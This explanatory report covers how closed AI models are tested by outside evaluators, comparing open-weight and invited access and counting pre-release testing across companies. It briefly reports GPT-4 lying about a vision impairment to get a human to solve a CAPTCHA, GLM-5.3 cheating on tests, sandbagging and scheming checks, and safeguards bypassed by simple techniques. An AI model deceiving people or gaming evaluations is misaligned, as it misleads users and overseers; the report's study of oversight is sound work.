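# Outside evaluation of closed AI models: how often it happens and what it achieves

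## Closed models and the proposal to invite outside evaluators

Outside evaluation of an AI model means testing by people who do not work for the company that built it. Anyone can test an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its replies. The developer therefore largely controls what they can find out. Since the early 2020s, researchers have proposed that developers of closed models give some outsiders more access than paying customers get, as a partial substitute for publishing the model.

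### Weights, and why companies keep them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs. Running a model also requires its architecture, which is the code that defines its structure, and inference code, which uses the trained model to produce outputs. Because inference code is easy to write, someone who has the weights and the architecture has nearly everything needed to run the model.

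Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta gave away, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million in computing. Running it took two rented chips, at about $4 an hour for the pair.

People who have a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new trade or language, but it can also remove the model's refusals or add a dangerous skill. Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to remove. For example, a user could turn off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Developers cannot recall a published model or make anyone install a corrected version.

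Companies keep weights private for commercial reasons and out of worry about misuse, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters. In 2023 DeepMind gave the public no access to its Chinchilla model, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 through APIs, where they could filter requests and enforce rules on users. The misuse that most concerned Seger and colleagues was help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme harms. That judgement is now dated, at least in computer security. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), used to list finding new security exploits and fixes among the things AI would probably do at some point. It has since removed the item, noting that AI systems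 can now do this.

### Who the outsiders are

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer assesses a model or its safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count three kinds of work as third-party evaluation in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI. These are tests for dangerous capabilities, robustness checks, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Evaluators may do the work before release, usually on a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development), or afterwards on the public product. Their access can range from typing in questions to inspecting the model's weights.

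The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside evaluators as a complement to a company's own testing. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Forum says outsiders can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, test its safety claims with their own methods, and supply skills or staff it lacks. These all help the developer, whereas people who ask for open weights usually want to hold the developer to account.

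Professional evaluators are only some of the outside stakeholders, a term that covers anyone with a stake in a model who is not on the developer's payroll. Governments, academics and civil society groups belong here, as do ordinary users and the communities that a model affects whether or not they use it. The organisations that test closed models most prominently are fewer, and Hurel and colleagues describe most of the following:

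- METR measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend; Apollo Research's *About Apollo* records a test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.
- SecureBio tests capabilities that bear on biological weapons, and the safeguards around them, and has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
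- Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity evaluations.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers; in 2025 the government refocused it on national security.

### From structured access to a list of substitutes

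The proposal grew out of an argument about APIs. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives people both. An interface lets people use the model while the developer keeps the file, and with it the power to set rules, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane called this controlled use structured access, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane thought that better interfaces could restore some of what researchers lose when a model stays closed. For instance, a researcher might upload a program that analyses a model's inner workings, and the developer would run it on the private model and send back the results. Shevlane also raised the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome,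 and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum of access for outside researchers.

Seger and colleagues took up the idea a year later and asked which benefits of open-sourcing it could preserve. (By open-sourcing they mean publishing at least a model's architecture and weights, whatever the licence.) When anyone can read a program's code, more people look for faults than any company could employ. How well this benefit carries over to AI depends on the fault. A discrete bug, such as a login problem or an exposed file, is fairly simple for the developer to fix once somebody reports it. People can report such bugs without having the weights, although testers without full access to the materials will miss some. A large and varied pool of testers helps most with complex safety problems. Large models acquire abilities that nobody planned and that smaller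 predecessors lacked, and some are discovered only months after release, when a user finds the right prompt or connects the model to other software. Some testers also need to fine-tune the model to see what abilities it could gain.

So openness is most useful for the faults that are hardest to find, as Seger and colleagues concede. Their case for keeping models closed covers only the highly capable ones they expected in the near future, holds "at least initially", and depends on the claim that other arrangements can provide some of the benefits of openness at less risk. They propose four such arrangements for outside evaluation.

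Privileged access for auditors comes closest to what open weights provide. Auditors may be government departments, private expert bodies or a mixture, and they either test the model before release or check the developer's own tests. Much red teaming requires only sending prompts and reading replies. If auditors need to fine-tune the model, the developer can let named recipients download the weights, or keep the weights on its own servers and offer a research API with wider permissions than customers have. Downloaded weights can leak. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and a week later they were on the open internet. A research API avoids that risk, but it lets the developer restrict how much fine-tuning auditors do and with what data.

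Seger and colleagues credit Miles Brundage and colleagues with the idea of a community of professional red-teamers. It would include AI researchers, security professionals and people from high-risk fields where a model might be used. Companies unwilling to build their own red team could share the cost, and members could teach one another which attacks work. But if each company picks its own testers from the pool, it can still capture the process or narrow it to the risks it already worries about.

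Staged release means putting out successively larger versions of a model behind an API, with a pause at each step to watch how people use and misuse it. If the developer has to add many safeguards between steps, that is a good sign that publishing the weights would lead to abuse, since users could then remove the safeguards. The developer loses market share if competitors do not pause as well, and the public waits longer for the model's benefits. Staged release is an odd fit as a form of outside evaluation because the public supplies the behaviour but the developer does most of the observing, though OpenAI did give research institutions access during the staged release of GPT-2 so that they could study its biases and ways to detect its text. If new abilities appear only in larger models, the developer also learns little about the next version from a trouble-free trial of a smaller one, a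 difficulty that Seger and colleagues do not spell out.

Safety bounties are rewards for members of the public who find and responsibly report new failures. They are the only one of the four that doesn't require the developer to vet participants in advance. OpenAI tried a version with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 worth of API prizes, and received more than 1,500 submissions despite little publicity. It reported few discoveries beyond what its internal red teams already knew, although the entries did show which lines of attack people commonly try. It is also unclear how much bounty hunters can discover when they work only through an API.

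### The conditions, and the "friendly" auditor

Seger and colleagues do not think that these arrangements will work by themselves. Their conditions, which they scatter through the discussion without numbering them, come to four:

1. Someone other than the developer selects the evaluators.
2. The evaluators get enough access to run the tests that the risk calls for.
3. Their reports go to the public, or at least to a government overseer.
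4. The developer has a duty to respond to the findings and to disclose what it did about them.

They are a convenient but demanding test for any real arrangement. The third is the loosest. A report that only an official reads may well restrain a company, but other researchers can't check it, and being able to check is a large part of the benefit of open weights.

The condition on selection is there because in 2023 each developer alone chose its auditor and decided how the audit would run, and nothing stopped it from choosing an "easy" or "friendly" one. Even an honest auditor may be friendly, either because it depends on the developer for money or because it shares the developer's view of which risks matter and tests rigorously for only those. A developer that admits only such auditors gets accurate reports that contain little to embarrass it. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments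 to consider mandatory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, along with standards for audit quality, because the field is so young that outsiders have trouble judging an auditor's skill.

A company can show favouritism without planning to, since one with more requests for access than it can handle will tend to admit people it knows and those whose work suits its market interests. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body with members from several sectors could decide who gets access, and name Britain's newly founded Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. They would also have this body decide how much access each researcher gets, because of a subtler problem they call "independence by permissions". Researchers may do honest and independent work but only on the questions that the developer's permissions allow. With the newest models, they may not even know which permissions to request,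 since the developer knows far more about the model and has no clear reason to share that knowledge.

### GPT-4 in 2023

An early example was already available in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on tests and safeguards that the company published with the model in March 2023. It describes how OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, whom it began recruiting in August 2022. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought it likely that its recruiting favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This is close to the friendly-auditor problem, though without bad intent.

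The best-known part of the exercise was the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team is now called METR (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. ARC placed the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether that program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and the installation of a language model on a new server. In one exchange, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether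 it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test.

The weak point was ARC's access to the model. ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. The earlier versions had been held back partly by their limits in these two areas. Money was not the problem, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the exercise as a partnership and adds that METR takes no payment for such work. OpenAI chose the evaluator and published the result in its own document. It also wrote there that ARC would have to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" of these capabilities. The card lists those experiments as a next step, although OpenAI was already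 launching the model.

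## What open weights allow that invited evaluation does not, and the reverse

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights, ARC could have fine-tuned the model and tested the exact version that everybody else was using, but its findings would have come too late to change the release. Most of the differences in the table arise because open weights allow deeper and freer study, while an invitation lets evaluators start earlier and see things that the weights don't contain.

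| Function | Open weights | Invited evaluation of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Anyone with the skill and the hardware | People the developer admits |
| Fine-tuning | Any data, any amount | As far as the developer permits |
| Studying internals | All the weights, but seldom the training data | What the developer chooses to show |
| Repeating a test | The same file remains the same model | The developer can change or retire the model |
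| Publishing | Needs nobody's approval | Often needs the developer's approval |
| Patching | Anyone can fix their own copy | Only the developer can, but for all users at once |
| Testing before release | Only if the developer also invites outsiders | Yes |
| Information on training and safeguards | What the developer publishes | Can include confidential material |
| Sight of internal use | None | Possible if the developer agrees |
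| Fixing or withholding the model | Too late once the weights are out | Still possible, if the developer acts |

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and none needed Zhipu's permission to start or to publish. CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI lists two October studies of the model in *Open-weight models*. Irregular's tests produced unflattering results, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Invited testers have less freedom to publish, and contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening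 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require them to get written approval first.

Outsiders can run an open-weight model only if they have enough computing power. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single high-end chip. The leading open models need far more hardware, and Seger and colleagues note that safety researchers outside the companies sometimes can't run the most capable models even when they have the weights.

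Researchers who do have the hardware can keep working with the same model, because its provider cannot change or withdraw it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, counts this among the benefits of open weights. When two researchers get different results through an API, they may not know whether one of them made a mistake or the developer changed the model in between.

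Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals, which UK AISI needs to do for some of its own safety work. But the weights don't show how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. A researcher who finds a bias in such a model may be unable to trace it to its source.

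Open weights make it easier for a business to patch its own copy of a model, but harder to patch every copy. OpenAI found gpt-oss generally worse than its closed o4-mini model at keeping users from overriding the instructions of the business that runs it. It pointed out that the business can fine-tune its own copy to resist the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) that it encounters. A customer of a closed model usually has to wait for the developer to do this. But a fix to one copy protects only that copy, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Users of open models may also have a reason to refuse safety updates, because these often remove a function, as Seger and colleagues observe, while ordinary software updates tend to add or repair functions.

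### Discrete bugs and complex safety problems

How much these differences matter depends on the kind of fault. Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs from other faults. Because a discrete bug is self-contained, one competent person can find and describe it, often without the weights, and the developer can then confirm and fix it.

A complex safety problem has no clear boundaries, and at the start nobody knows what to look for. Finding a model's unused abilities, which Seger and colleagues call "capability overhang", requires trying many uses. A virologist, a teacher and a bank clerk will try different ones, so there is a case for letting more people test the model. There is also a case for giving them deeper access, because some behaviours appear only after fine-tuning.

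Finding a problem may not be enough to fix it. Developers do not understand the inner workings of large models well enough to locate every cause. Some biases come from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely. Because a model's answers vary by chance, a fix may only make bad answers rarer.

Different kinds of research therefore need different access. Measuring what a model can do often requires only prompts and replies. Alignment research, which tries to make models act on people's preferences and values, typically requires fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires nearly full access, because the researcher has to alter parameters and watch what changes. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that opening the largest models would not yet help much, because interpretability methods were still too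 immature for them. This reason for waiting weakens as the methods improve.

### An example: does a safety behaviour survive further training?

A researcher may want to know whether a model that declines dangerous requests will still decline them after an insurance company fine-tunes it on thousands of harmless letters to customers.

If she can download the weights, she can run a controlled experiment. She records how often the original model declines a fixed set of requests, then trains one copy on the letters and another on unrelated harmless text, repeating the measurement at intervals. By comparing the copies, she can tell whether the letters matter or whether any training would have the same effect. She also has to distinguish refusal from inability, since a model that gives a useless answer has not declined. She can then say that the behaviour lasted, or faded after a certain amount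 of training, for this model and this data, and others can repeat the experiment on the same weights. A single clear failure would show that training can remove the behaviour, but she cannot show that it would survive all training, because somebody may use data that she never tried.

With a restricted fine-tuning API, she can draw a firm conclusion from only one of the two possible results. The developer limits the data and the amount of training and, as Seger and colleagues point out, may also withhold the resulting weights. If the model stops declining requests despite these limits, she has shown that harmless training can weaken the behaviour. If it still declines, the behaviour may be robust, but the training may also have been too short, the developer may have screened out the examples that mattered, or a separate filter may be blocking the requests before they reach the model. She can't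 tell which without the developer's help. What she has learned is useful mainly to customers of that API, who face the same limits.

Plain chat access doesn't let her answer the question, because she can measure how often the current version declines but cannot train it. Comparing it with the next version won't help much either, because the developer will have changed many things and doesn't have to say which.

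### What an invitation adds

Invited evaluators can start before the public has the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, and those working on cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which they checked for signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance in tests. Open models allow some of this too, since anyone can read gpt-oss's full reasoning, but outsiders have that access before release only if the developer invites them.

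A model's weights do not record what went into its training, how the developer monitors users, or what the developer's own staff do with the model. Staff use matters because companies use some models that they do not sell. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a model never leaves the company, outsiders can study it only by invitation.

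The developer of a closed model can also still act on what it learns. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders of computer systems. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while attackers had nothing comparable. Anthropic chose to restrict access itself, and an outside evaluator could not have forced it to. But if the weights had already been public, Anthropic could not have restricted access either.

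### Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

If open models were nearly as capable as closed ones, outsiders could study the open ones instead of asking companies for access. This depends partly on how far open models lag, and estimates of the lag vary with the method used to measure it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

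Epoch AI found that the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 was, on average, four months behind the leading closed model. It measured the lag from the last time the leading closed model was not better than that day's open model by a statistically significant margin. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI agents can complete.

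Estimates for computer security are somewhat longer. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. In a later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), UK AISI found that the open model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as the closed model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

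These figures probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The comparisons also exclude unreleased closed models. Three to seven months is a fair range for the lag behind released models, but the lag behind unreleased ones is unknown.

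A lag of that size hardly matters for some purposes. The researcher with the insurance letters can learn a good deal about how fine-tuning affects refusals in general from a model half a year behind, and may learn more from it than from a closed model she can only prompt.

The lag between closed and open models matters much more when evaluators want to know what a particular new model can do, because abilities sometimes improve in jumps. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability since it began testing. It warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Until an open model did, nobody could study that level of ability on downloaded weights.

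Findings about safeguards transfer even less well from open models to closed ones. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. Still, the developer of a closed model can put filters and monitoring around it, while a person who runs downloaded weights can leave them off. One can therefore learn little about how well Claude's protections work by studying how GLM-5.3 refuses requests. The lag in months measures ability, and two models with the same score may differ considerably in training and behavior.

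### Openness at the frontier and irreversible release

Nobody would need a stand-in if developers opened the most capable models too. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that they should, for four reasons. First, auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to plant security holes in code. Second, developers can adapt open models, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Third, open models can protect privacy, because a hospital that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to trust a company's promise about patient data. Fourth, if everyone comes to need frontier AI and only a few firms rent it out, those firms will have great power over everyone else.

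Invited evaluation can partly address the first of these, since a developer can show auditors the weights without publishing them. It does not protect a hospital's privacy or make a small firm less dependent on its supplier.

The commentary also argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of harm, and that in 2025 even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. The second claim no longer holds in computer security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

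The case against open release is that it cannot be undone. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a dangerous model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies already made stay in circulation. Seger and colleagues add an argument from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders, because attackers could often have found it anyway and a patch is quick to write and distribute. Publishing a capable AI model gives attackers more help that they could not have got otherwise, while remedies are slow, partial and hard to distribute. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative because the balance differs from model to model.

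Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, from August 2026, reports that Hugging Face used an earlier model in the series, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

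*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a way to make such disputes more exact. Anyone who claims that restriction gains time or that release spreads benefits should first name the groups affected, what each could use instead, and what protection will be ready and when. Applied to outside evaluation, this exercise suggests that keeping a model closed hinders some evaluators much more than others. An institute with an invitation loses little, while a university group without one has to wait for an open model of similar ability, and even then will be studying a different model.

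### gpt-oss: invited review before an open release

Developers can also combine the two approaches. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before the release, which could not be undone, the company asked whether a malicious person could fine-tune the larger model to a dangerous level of capability in biology or computer security, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

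Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to answer them by training a version of the model to be as capable as possible in both fields. That version still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" danger threshold. It might slightly increase biological capability compared with other open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

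Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with its authors. They did not repeat the experiment, because OpenAI thought that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure for it. This also limits what open weights achieve, since anyone was free to repeat the worst-case test after the release but few had the means. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One change corrected a test on laboratory protocols that had overestimated the models' performance.

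METR's own account (2025) is more reserved. METR had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but METR counted eight. OpenAI had limited the review to proposals relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and nobody asked it to consider what an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed might do with the model. Its main unresolved concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model, but did not know what result would have stopped the release.

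METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. By then anyone could test gpt-oss and publish the results without asking OpenAI, but the draft remained confidential.

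## How often outsiders test closed models

Four of the nine companies in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described outside testing of their leading model before release. The share depends a good deal on whether one counts companies, closed models or individual releases. The twice-yearly index is the fullest comparison, but no public register lists every outside test. OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its work on gpt-oss, though a single release can't show how common the practice is.

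### Nine companies in June 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, above all AI. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered it. An independent panel of seven experts then graded the companies on six areas of safety practice.

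The grades depend on judgement, since panellists could weight the evidence as they liked. That evidence included whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which not everyone would count as a safety practice. The entries on outside testing are more factual, covering who the testers were, what access they had and whether they could publish. But companies decide what to disclose, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true.

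The table shows the entries for each company's flagship model next to those from the November 2025 edition, which covered eight companies and mostly earlier models.

| Company | Flagship, June 2026 | Weights | Outside testers before release | Entry in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | UK AISI | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, individual red-teamers | Nine named organisations |
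| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Tested, testers unnamed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Nothing found |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Closed | Nothing found | Tested, testers unnamed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | Nothing found | Nothing found |
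| Z.ai | GLM 5 | Open | None, according to Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open | Nothing found | Not covered |

A company counts as tested whether it had one outside tester or eight, though more testers doesn't necessarily mean harder tests. Anthropic had one, UK AISI, which examined Opus 4.7's cyber abilities and looked for behaviour that might point to misalignment (goals or habits that its developers did not intend). Meta named eight for Muse Spark. Scale AI and Handshake AI tried to get harmful answers out of the model, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Irregular tested its cyber abilities. The other four, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, worked on biosecurity, helping to model threats, run tests and interpret results.

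An entry may also cover only some of the risks. Anthropic's entry on external testing includes no outside test in biology. But elsewhere the index lists nine biology experts and two chemistry experts who red-teamed Opus 4.7, and another biological test that Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. If those experts came from outside Anthropic, the entry is incomplete, though that depends largely on whether a hired specialist counts as an outside evaluator or as a temporary member of the company's own team.

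### Leaving out the open models

Outsiders tested four of the nine flagship models (44%) before release. But three of the other five, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5 and Mistral Large 3, had open weights, so anyone could test them after release without an invitation. Of the six closed flagships, outsiders tested four (67%) before release. The exceptions were xAI's Grok 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

The higher figure is better for judging whether companies that withhold their weights offer outsiders something in return. But testing open models also matters, because only a test before release can keep a dangerous one from the public.

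In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found outside testing at five of eight companies (63%). Among closed flagship models, the figure was four of five (80%). Both reported shares were lower half a year later, mostly because of which companies answered the survey.

Three companies, including Meta and Z.ai, switched between having recorded outside testing and having none. Meta had none for Llama 4, an open model, but plenty for Muse Spark, a closed one. In 2025, Z.ai told the institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry, evaluated its models for "general safety issues". In 2026, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

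The third company, xAI, may not have changed its practice. In the 2025 survey, it said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers. In 2026 it did not return the survey, for the first time since the index's first edition, and the Grok 4.1 system card doesn't specify any outside testing. If xAI had repeated its 2025 answer, the count would have been five of nine companies (56%) and five of six closed flagships (83%). There are so few companies that this one answer would have made the second figure rise instead of fall.

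Google DeepMind's entry improved, but this did not change the count. In 2025 the company described its testers only as civil society and commercial organisations, while in 2026 the institute could name three. Outsiders can ask those three what they did, whereas they had no way to check xAI's 2025 answer.

### Counting releases

The index lists each company once per edition, however many models it releases. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model in just over five months of 2026: 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. A company that invites outsiders to test only one of four models can look the same in the index as a company that invites them to test all four.

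METR publishes a dated list of its evaluation reports and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as work done without company involvement. Only one of those four models, Opus 5.5, is on the list (25%). UK AISI had tested Opus 4.7, so outsiders tested at least two of the four.

Of the 15 entries on the full list, 12 are partnerships: one from 2023, three from 2024, six from 2025 and two from 2026. All 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three are reports produced without company involvement, all from 2025, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. None of the nine flagships in the summer index is on the list. METR worked with OpenAI on AI research and loss of control around that time, but according to the index, this work did not directly concern GPT-5.5.

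Counting only METR's reports understates how often outsiders test closed models. Outsiders tested at least seven OpenAI releases between August 2025 and November 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's list has reports on three of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 has a section on outside cyber evaluations. Its card for GPT-5.6 has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which examined sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests).

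It is harder to say what share of OpenAI's releases those seven represent, because it depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent documents, including cards for an image generator and for a tool that detects child sexual abuse material, and several addenda for updated models. If each of these counts as a release, outsiders would have to test almost continuously to cover a high share. Counting only new flagships would let a developer make large changes in an update without affecting the share tested. A sensible rule might be to count every release that adds significantly to what a model can do, but identifying those releases usually depends on the developer's own tests.

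### Since 2024

Regular testing is also recent, judging by METR's list. After the March 2023 report on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, the next partnership report came almost 17 months later, in August 2024. As of May 2024, METR had had no special access for about a year, as far as the public record showed, but many people in AI safety still assumed that it routinely saw new models before the public did.

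Companies did use outside red-teamers in that period, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. But a specialist spending perhaps ten hours trying to draw out harmful answers differs from a team running tests it spent thousands of hours building. The main exception was Google DeepMind, which gave outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, let them turn off the safety filters, and paid them for their time. It had also given UK AISI some limited access.

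By the summer of 2026 four companies were describing tests by named organisations, and several of those organisations worked for more than one developer. Apollo Research had tested flagship models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SecureBio and Irregular had tested for OpenAI and Meta. Specialist evaluators hardly existed as a profession in early 2024, but their testing had become a normal part of major releases, at least at those four companies.

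The growth has not been steady. METR published no partnership report between November 2025 and late June 2026, although GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out in that time. This does not necessarily mean that companies refused access. METR ran a separate risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026, and it now proposes to study what happens inside developers: their internal incidents, whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research. An evaluator with limited staff may well consider this a better use of its time than testing each new model.

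### Checking the company's own tests

Most of the evidence in a system card comes from the developer's own tests, which outsiders who test the model do not necessarily check. For GPT-5.5, the index lists four evaluations of whether the model could speed up AI development. OpenAI ran all four, and two used problems from its internal research that no outsider would have had.

The index therefore has a separate entry for independent review. To qualify, a company must commission outside experts to verify that its dangerous-capability evaluations were accurate and properly run, and to judge the quality of the evaluations and the company's interpretation of the results. The entry reads "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

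This is compatible with METR's website, which has a section for reviews of developers' risk assessments, and with the gpt-oss review, which was also work of this kind. The index covers one flagship per company, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's flagship in either edition. Companies also make some risk assessments in documents separate from any one model's system card. For example, Anthropic's overall judgement of the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 comes from a risk report it published in August 2026, before it released the model. An outsider might review such a report without the review appearing in the card. METR's most recent risk assessment exercise ran from August to October 2026, too late for the summer index.

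The count of zero documented reviews for those nine flagships is therefore fair, but such reviews do happen. They are rare enough that a reader of a system card should assume nobody outside the company has checked the developer's own results unless the card says so.

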